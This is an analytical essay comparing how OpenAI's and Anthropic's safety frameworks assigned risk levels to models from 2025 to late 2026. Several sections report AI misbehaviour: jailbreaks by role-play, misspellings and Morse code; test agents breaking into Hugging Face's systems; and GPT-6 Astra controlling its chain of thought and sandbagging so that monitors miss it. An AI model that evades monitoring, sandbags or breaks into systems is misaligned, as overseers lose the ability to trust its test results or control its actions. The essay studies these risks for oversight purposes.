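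All five models were rated Medium for persuasion, so the ratings did not distinguish between them. But OpenAI also dropped the persuasion levels above Medium, and it is hard to see what it gained from that apart from saving the cost of testing.

### Did Low and Medium really do nothing?

In a change log at the end of version 2, OpenAI explained that it dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the two remaining thresholds, by contrast, "map to specific operational commitments".

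This is nearly right as a description of the written rules, since the 2023 framework set no new requirements until a model reached High. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies and had no stake in the revision, made the same point about eight months before OpenAI did. When the GPT-4o card came out, Stein-Perlman wrote in a forum post, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, that the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all" and that the High ones were "alarmingly high".

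The system cards suggest that OpenAI still used the Medium level to help decide what to work on, as it had intended in its 2023 framework. With o1, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and concentrated on weapons and persuasion "given these risks recently rose to Medium". The *o3-mini System Card* describes extra monitoring in the same two categories "given their Medium risk levels". For deep research, OpenAI cited the Medium ratings in all four categories as a reason for further protections.

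But safeguards did not depend closely on levels. OpenAI introduced new monitoring for cyberattacks with o3-mini and also monitored for them with GPT-4.5, though both models were rated Low in cybersecurity. When it explained the added protections for o3-mini and deep research, it mentioned their general gains in capability alongside the ratings, and staff would probably have noticed those gains without a label. OpenAI's explanation for dropping the levels therefore looks somewhat overstated, but not false. Medium helped guide the company's attention, but there is little sign that a model's safeguards would have been very different without it.

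Maintaining the boundary between Low and Medium also took work. To decide whether GPT-4o was Low or Medium in persuasion, OpenAI ran experiments with thousands of people, though it could have released the model at either level. By 2025 it was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. However, it did not give this work as a reason for merging the levels, and outside persuasion the merge probably saved little of it, because the company needs much the same tests to find out whether a model is approaching High.

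### What readers lost

Mowshowitz accepted most of the case for the merge. He agreed that every new OpenAI model would be at least Low, that everyone had considered Medium models safe to release, and that "every decent model" would by now be at least Medium. He was still sorry to lose the levels, because they had helped him think about how models differed.

He had treated the four levels as points on a continuous scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical), and gave the November 2023 version of GPT-4 about 2.1 for cybersecurity, 1.7 for weapons, 1.5 for persuasion and 1.8 for autonomy. The numbers were guesses, but he could use them to disagree precisely with OpenAI and to ask how dangerous a 2 was and what might change that. The levels also came with a simple chart that anyone could read.

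His claim about decent models was a little premature. GPT-4.5 came out less than seven weeks before the revision and was rated Low in two of the four categories. Applying the merge to the five models in the table would have put them all below High in every category and reduced the entropy of their combined ratings from 1.92 bits to zero.

For later models, the loss was probably much smaller. Deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, was already rated Medium in every category, so OpenAI's later leading models almost certainly would have been too. The old boundary could still have separated them from smaller and cheaper models, but not from each other. Mowshowitz's guesses for 2023 all lie within half a point of 2, where Medium begins, which is why that boundary was so useful then. By February 2025, the interesting question in biology was how close a model was to 3.

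OpenAI could have added a threshold in the upper half of Medium, at the point where a model begins to help novices with some steps of making a weapon but not yet all of them. Deep research might then have had a different rating from GPT-4.5. Instead, the company merged the levels at the bottom of the scale and did not divide the range where many models fell.

Readers who want more detail can still look at the test results, because OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations in each category for major releases. Other readers could tell from deep research's Medium rating in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI had given, that the company considered the jump in hacking scores important. Under version 2, deep research would have had the same label as GPT-4o. In the deep research card, OpenAI called informing the world about the model's improved cyber capabilities a necessary part of preparing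 for High risk.

### The new release rule

OpenAI could have merged Low and Medium without changing the substance of its 2023 limit on releases, even though that limit used the word "Medium". It could still have required every model to be below High with its safeguards in place. It could also have kept all four levels and allowed the release of High models with good enough safeguards. The merge changed how OpenAI describes its less capable models. The new release rule was a separate change to what OpenAI must show before it sells the more capable ones.

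Both versions of the framework allow OpenAI to release a model that would be High without safeguards. OpenAI used to need a lower score on the same tests with safeguards in place, but now its Safety Advisory Group, and then its leadership, must judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Low test scores with safeguards in place had already stopped being reliable evidence of low risk. On questions about making a biological weapon, deep research without safeguards scored above 20 percent for every stage of the process. With safeguards, it refused to answer and scored zero on the stages that involve physical work. But outside testers had got round some of its refusals on other dangerous subjects by using role-play, misspellings and Morse code. Despite the zero scores, OpenAI rated the model Medium both with and without safeguards. It had likewise rated o1 and o3-mini the same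 with and without safeguards, "to err on the side of caution".

This caution blocked no releases while every model was Medium. But once a model reached High, giving the protected version the same rating as the unprotected one would have barred its release under OpenAI's own rule. In February 2025, the company expected to reach High in biology soon. By April, it had to choose between trusting a test it considered flawed, keeping its next models off the market, and changing the rule. OpenAI never described the decision this way, and it may have revised the rule only because the test was bad. The old rule would also have allowed the release of o3, which came out just after the revision, because o3 was below High.

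Mowshowitz called the new rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments", but also "not a functional change", since OpenAI had always planned to deal with High models by adding safeguards. Both can be true if the retreat is in how firmly OpenAI bound itself. Under the old rule, outsiders could check whether a model had scored Medium. Version 2 has better measures, such as how often expert attackers succeed and how quickly the company blocks a new jailbreak, and OpenAI sets a target for each safeguard. But it doesn't specify in advance what results are good enough, so an outsider can't easily tell when OpenAI has broken the rule.

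The advisory group can also consider other companies' models. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The 2023 rule had no such exception.

Knowing how far a model is above the High threshold also matters more under the new rule. Mowshowitz doubted that refusals, monitoring and checks on users would stop determined attackers for long, particularly with a model well above the threshold. OpenAI's advisers are supposed to consider the model's capability when they judge its safeguards, but the public sees only the High label.

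## How have OpenAI's two remaining levels sorted its models since?

Since April 2025, OpenAI's levels have separated its models best in cybersecurity, where designations have risen from below High to Critical. In biology, every leading model since July 2025 has been rated High. In AI self-improvement, only one released model has reached High, in November 2026.

| Model | Released | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
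|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High (precaution) | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5 thinking | August 2025 | High (precaution) | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | High (precaution) | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High (precaution) | Critical | Below High |
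| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

"Precaution" marks the designations that OpenAI explicitly described as precautionary. Some of the others may be precautionary too, because OpenAI usually writes that it is "treating" a model as High, which commits the company to the safeguards but not to a claim about what the model can do.

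### Sixteen months of High in biology

OpenAI warned in February 2025 that its models were close to High in biology, but o3 and o4-mini were still rated below it that April. In June, company executives said they expected the next models to cross the threshold soon. Fortune (2025) reported the executives' warning and called High the company's "highest risk tier", although Critical was above it. That mistake is easier to make now that Low and Medium are gone, because the word "High" doesn't suggest a level above it.

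ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. The reasoning version of GPT-5 followed a few weeks later. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model could meaningfully help a novice, but it applied the High safeguards to both as a precaution.

More than a year later, the company was still unsure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of the practical laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack, with cutoffs based on how well human experts do. Astra passed three of them. It passed one of the three only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63 percent to 90, above the cutoff of 80. OpenAI thinks that two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart. It concluded that it should treat Astra as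 High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies with real people might change its mind.

Astra still falls clearly short of Critical. OpenAI uses four tests for that threshold, in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, and Astra missed the cutoff on all four. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, it was clearly better on one test, about equal on two and worse on the fourth. The cutoffs are tentative, and OpenAI writes that setting them is difficult. For three of them, it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

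GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are both rated High in biology. That makes sense if they are about equally capable, but the shared rating may hide some progress. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before release and gave it the highest score it had yet recorded on a virology test. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, Astra reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of two other tests, Astra did slightly worse than the older model on one and clearly worse on the other.

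### From below High to High in cybersecurity

The unnamed level below High covered a wide range of hacking ability. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. In November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised in coding, scored 76 percent, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI rated neither model High in cybersecurity, so both were at the same level even though the score had nearly tripled in three months.

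To compensate for this, OpenAI warned in December that it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to get that designation, in February 2026. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. In March, OpenAI applied the same safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

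The GPT-5.6 family followed in July. OpenAI treated all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and biology, and none reached High in self-improvement. In August the company updated the versions of Sol and Luna used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* repeats the same designations.

By then the evidence for High in cybersecurity was much stronger than it had been in February, and the question was whether Sol had reached Critical. OpenAI had Sol attack the Chromium and Firefox browsers. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but never assembled a complete working one on its own, which put it below Critical. OpenAI nonetheless released it in phases and with stronger safeguards than before, partly because tests can't capture every way of using a model. OpenAI reports strengthening its cybersecurity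 safeguards with every launch since February, even though the label has stayed at High.

### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI was tightening its controls before it became worried about Astra. In July, agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause affected some of Astra's training, though Astra had no part in the break-in.

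On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new test results and its experts' views that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities.

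OpenAI said on 18 August that some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements, but that a significant number of other jobs were still on hold, along with the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of that used by the activity it monitors.

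On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

### Had Astra really reached Critical?

OpenAI did not present this designation as a precaution. One piece of evidence was Astra's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of a web browser into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent even at its lowest reasoning setting. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the flaws seem to have been in Astra's training data. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second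 version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time on this version, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Tests on real, widely used software give better evidence. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. It took 29 hours to build a complete working attack on a well-protected browser. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra spent another 12 hours adapting the attack until it worked on the public version too. It also found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to assemble a complete attack of this kind.

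Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can qualify as Critical through attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts described successes against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular found none against the best-protected targets, so a strict reader could argue that Astra had not quite met this condition. The alternative condition, inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal, is equally open to interpretation. If OpenAI misclassified Astra, it chose the more cautious level. At the end of September, it softened its wording in an appendix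 about agents that run on Astra, writing that it was "treating" the model as Critical.

The 2025 revision probably made this designation easier, because nothing in Astra's results comes close to the old requirement of exploits "across all software projects". If OpenAI had kept the old condition, it could have left Astra at High with GPT-5.6 Sol, unless it relied on the alternative. Changing this threshold seems to have separated recent models more than any change OpenAI made at the bottom of the scale.

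### Did OpenAI halt development?

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It must also reduce the risks sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI set stricter requirements for work on Astra and paused only the work that did not meet them. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is also a poor example of the rule, because OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure its training systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) nevertheless mentions the pause together with the framework's commitment, and calls it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction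 to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had underscored their urgency.

OpenAI never officially considered Astra Critical and its safeguards inadequate at the same time. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical, and the rule applies to models that reach that level. When it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, it had already put new requirements in place, restarted its large training run and decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

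OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule more closely than its wording. It acted more than three weeks before it was sure, and it required each job to comply with the new controls before resuming. That is stricter in one respect than the rule, which requires OpenAI only to specify adequate safeguards before continuing, not to finish building them. But "halt further development" most naturally means all development of the model, and some of Astra's continued.

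### A standard, or a judgement?

Outsiders cannot apply the rule without knowing what a Critical standard is. OpenAI published a fairly detailed list of controls. The company encrypts copies of the model and isolates risky jobs so that no single break-in gives access to the internet. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it internally. Some requirements are precise. For example, staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

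The list is not a general standard for release. OpenAI says it aims for safeguards that "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems and that quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It did not announce beforehand how often attackers would have to succeed, or how many harmful actions the monitors would have to miss, for the safeguards to count as having failed. Its Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient for this particular launch based on an internal report, which the public saw only in summary, and the leadership agreed.

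The test results in that summary are encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests on a set of prompts designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

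Monitoring may be the weaker part. OpenAI relies on it as a second line of defence if the model acts against instructions, and much of it involves reading the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions to control that text in 93 percent of cases, up from 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but also found it better behaved.

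Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about the behaviour, writing that GPT-6 Astra "seemed pretty misaligned to me". GPT-6.2 then proved even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicted that reading the chain of thought would soon have little value where it matters most, if it still had any. He accepted that, "for now", monitors that also see a model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Similarly, in OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw the whole record of a model's activity did much better than those that saw only its reasoning.

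### Differences within one family

Comparing models of the same generation is the best way to check whether the levels still separate models, because they share much of their training and OpenAI tests them with the same methods. On 22 September it released two models cheaper than Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra.

| Cybersecurity test | GPT-6 Luna (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
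|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| ExploitBench with recent flaws | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in browser components) | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of restricted environments) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 45.5% |

On ExploitBench and SEC-Bench Pro, the biggest gap is between Luna and Sol, which are both labeled High. On the two harder tests, Luna and Sol both do badly and Astra is far ahead. The harder tests are closer to what Critical describes because they involve recent or unknown flaws that a model can't simply remember, so the threshold between Sol and Astra seems to mark a real difference. But the High label doesn't reflect the gap between Luna and Sol, which could matter to a company deciding how closely to watch each model's users.

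The levels also led to different safeguards. Sol and Luna received the same ones as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, while Astra received OpenAI's strongest so far. OpenAI also skipped Luna's biology tests for Critical, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High. This assumes that a model worse at troubleshooting laboratory experiments will not be better at biological design.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and designated both Critical in cybersecurity. The cheaper Sol line thus went from High to Critical in at most eight weeks. Willison (2026) notes in a price comparison in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that there had been a GPT-6.1 Sol in between. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens (pieces of words), a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the ability that had led OpenAI to delay a model in August was available in an everyday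 product by November.

Across the five GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 models in the first table, the designations have an entropy of 0.97 bits in cybersecurity, 0.72 bits in self-improvement and zero in biology. The combined designations have 1.52 bits, less than the 1.92 bits for the five models from before the revision but far more than the zero for the GPT-5.6 family. Keeping the Low and Medium levels would almost certainly not have increased the entropy, because the only designations below High are in self-improvement, and OpenAI had already rated the much weaker o3-mini Medium in the category that preceded it.

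Entropy is higher because models have crossed thresholds that already existed in 2025. It may not stay higher in cybersecurity. Critical is the top level, so the designation could not show that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were what OpenAI called its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks.

### The first High in self-improvement

For 19 months, OpenAI designated none of its released models High in self-improvement. The High threshold describes an effect on OpenAI's whole research staff, but the company's tests measure only parts of the staff's work, such as finding bugs, speeding up code and training small models.

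GPT-6 Astra came fairly close to High in September. In one test, it solved 32 of 41 problems from OpenAI's own research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. That was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the company's cutoff for High. OpenAI also gave reasons to be cautious about good results. For example, Astra was better than its predecessor at training a small language model efficiently, but this does not show that it could design and run the training of a leading one.

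Eleven weeks later, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, and it did not describe this as a precaution. GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold, so self-improvement is the only category in which the two models' designations differ. EconoTimes put Astra's designation in its headline, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), although both models were designated Critical, one level higher, in cybersecurity.

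OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model with this designation that it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model had received the designation earlier. This matters more for self-improvement than for other categories, because a model can speed up OpenAI's research without the company ever selling it. If outsiders see the label only when a model is released, they may learn of it after the model has already sped up that research.

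GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement probably changed few of its safeguards. That rating requires only security controls, and the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity had already triggered stricter ones. OpenAI did increase its monitoring and check the model's alignment. Mowshowitz praised the company for "admitting this rather than dodging", but did not expect the added measures to be enough "if it mattered most".

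### What if a model hides its abilities?

A model may deliberately underperform on a test (sandbagging), so OpenAI's decisions that a model is below a threshold are less reliable than its decisions that a model has reached one.

OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could sandbag on instruction. When told to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model lowered its accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought flagged fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

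Astra did this only when told to, and knowing about the monitor did not by itself make it hide anything. The experiment therefore gives no direct reason to doubt the designations, but it does mean that OpenAI would have trouble noticing if one were wrong. This risk was greatest for Astra's designations below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, because both relied on the model falling short in tests.

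Mowshowitz raised this concern about GPT-6.2, which made little progress on the Critical-level biology tests and more often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. He doubted that either model should be rated Critical in biology, but wasn't confident, and said he would have worried more if OpenAI had not already rated both Critical in cybersecurity. The safeguards for that rating include stronger general security and monitoring, but they would only partly substitute for biology safeguards, because preventing help with a biological weapon also requires specific refusals and filters.

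### The announced rewrite

On 18 August, while much work on Astra was still on hold, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. It wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to take more account of the environments in which models operate. The Hugging Face incident was one reason. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools.

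Journalists described the plan in stronger terms than OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting a document "most of which dates back to 2023". The basic approach and the names High and Critical do date from then, but OpenAI changed the thresholds and the release rule in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had admitted its rulebook was outdated and was rewriting all of it. OpenAI's own announcement called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. It did not mention adding a level above Critical or defining in general terms which safeguards a Critical model needs.

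OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by early December 2026. When it designated GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, it still quoted version 2's High threshold for cybersecurity. Its November designations for GPT-6.2 used the same three risk categories and two named levels.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so the limits would depend on a model's general ability rather than on separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

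## Why did Anthropic split its thresholds and then rely on them less?

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, because the abilities it covered needed different safeguards. No model fell between the two new thresholds, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the lower one. By then the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it doubted that it could meet the requirements of the highest levels on its own. It now relies mainly on Risk Reports, which are long arguments about how dangerous its models are with their safeguards in place.

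### Separate names for dangers and safeguards

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave each model a single AI Safety Level (ASL), so a dangerous ability in biology could raise the requirements in every other risk category. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, kept the ASL names for safeguards only. Anthropic described dangerous abilities as separate thresholds and listed the safeguards each one required. A model could therefore need ASL-3 security but not ASL-3 protections against misuse.

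Version 2.0 also required Anthropic's staff to argue that a model was far enough below every threshold. Previously, the company had run fixed tests meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. After a year, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not measure this margin with confidence, and that it had not designed its tests in one risk category to establish it. If staff failed to make the new argument, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This rule made precautionary designations very likely once models began to pass all the quick tests.

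Anthropic also turned one threshold into a checkpoint, which triggers more thorough testing but not new safeguards. In 2023, it required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. It later decided that this ability, at the level it had in mind, did not justify them. The company added a threshold for AI research as well.

### The two halves

Version 2.1, published on 31 March 2025, divided the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reaches AI R&D-5 if it can "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which Anthropic defined as two years of normal progress in one year.

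Anthropic quantified normal progress by estimating how fast effective compute grew between 2018 and 2024. Each year, the computation used to train leading models grew about 4.2 times, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training a factor of 3. The product is about 35 times a year. Over two years, that is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

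Version 2.1 also added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that substantially help state programmes. Anthropic's test was whether a team with the skills of new biology PhDs could use the model to approximate a world-class state bioweapons team. The table shows all four thresholds as of May 2025.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft |
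| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme that already has experts | Probably ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case as well |

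Splitting the AI research threshold made sense on paper because the two new thresholds called for different safeguards. If a model does the work of junior staff, the main worry is that it will sabotage that work, so Anthropic wanted an argument about its alignment. Foreign governments would also want to steal a model that doubles the pace of AI progress, so Anthropic wanted security that could stop them.

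The same revision shows that Anthropic was already beginning to doubt the usefulness of levels. In version 2.1, the company withdrew its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Less than two months later, it released its first model under ASL-3 protections, with ASL-4 still mostly undefined.

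### A narrower ASL-3

Version 2.2, from 14 May 2025, changed one of the safeguards but none of the thresholds. ASL-3 security no longer had to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders or by employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders from this requirement.

Anthropic argued that CBRN-3 is mainly about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal a model. For AI R&D-4, it was worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft. The argument is reasonable for these two dangers, though a stolen model can also reach many people.

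The timing was awkward because Anthropic put the ASL-3 standard into effect later that month. The change probably made the standard easier to meet. "ASL-3" required somewhat less in late May than it had at the start of the month, which shows that the requirements behind a label can weaken even when no threshold changes.

### Did any model land between the halves?

Anthropic's split of its AI research threshold lasted almost eleven months and separated no models. Every model was designated below AI R&D-4, so the designations had an entropy of zero. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model of that period, was below AI R&D-4. The company removed that threshold two weeks later. The precautionary ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 concerned CBRN-3, not the split threshold.

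Anthropic came close to using the middle level without naming it. Ruling out AI R&D-4 was once easy because any model that could not do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks was automatically below both halves of the split threshold. That shortcut had probably stopped working by early 2026, given METR's estimate that Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. Anthropic then had to judge directly whether the model could replace a junior researcher, a difficulty it had already noted in the Opus 4.5 system card.

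Anthropic compensated by doing much of what AI R&D-4 would have required. It already had ASL-3 security because of biological risks. When it launched Opus 4.5, it also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine whether a misaligned model could do serious damage, much like the written case that AI R&D-4 called for. Anthropic had already practised on its summer 2025 models, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

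Opus 4.6 therefore had roughly the safeguards of a model at AI R&D-4, but was designated below that level. Under a strict reading of its own rules, Anthropic should have designated the model at AI R&D-4 as a precaution because the threshold was difficult to rule out, as it had done in biology. Anthropic maintained that it could still rule the threshold out. Either way, a reader who saw only the designation would have thought nothing had changed since 2025.

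Anthropic may have dropped the split just before it became useful. OpenAI's threshold for High in self-improvement, which like AI R&D-4 describes a model doing the work of research staff, separated GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. If Anthropic had kept AI R&D-4, some of its models from the second half of 2026 might have reached it without reaching the higher threshold, though the company would still have had trouble deciding which ones.

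### Why Anthropic lost faith in thresholds

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. In its explanation, Anthropic called preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so those tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

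This ambiguity made the thresholds less useful for one of their original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. A precautionary designation is poor evidence, because the company has to admit that it doesn't know whether the danger is real.

Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards affordable, but one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft, which describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

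The burden of the higher levels, and Anthropic's fear of bearing it while competitors did not, seem to explain more of the rewrite than the ambiguity does. Version 2.2 already handled uncertainty by treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold, and by Anthropic's own account this had worked in biology. This approach became much less attractive when the next threshold might require security that the company could not build.

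High costs can also affect how a company reads ambiguous evidence. GovAI reports that Anthropic saw perverse incentives in its old rules, because declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company facing those consequences has a reason to decide that its model is just below the threshold. Removing them should make Anthropic more willing to say that a model is dangerous, but saying so would then commit the company to less.

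### What version 3.0 put in their place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps thresholds but now pairs each with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to adopt the first set regardless of what its competitors do. The second set is what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic does not promise to do this alone.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the recommendations for the industry is small for weapons that novices might make. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections there and expects to meet the industry standard too. The gap is much wider for automated AI research. The industry recommendation includes security roughly at RAND's SL4, which should stop most state-backed thieves, and protection even against a company's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research,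 keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and get an outside review of its reports.

Anthropic also changed its risk categories. It divided biological and chemical weapons into known and novel ones, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons. A new category covers sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets. Its threshold depends partly on how people use a model, so the same model could be above the threshold when Anthropic uses it internally and below it when a customer uses it.

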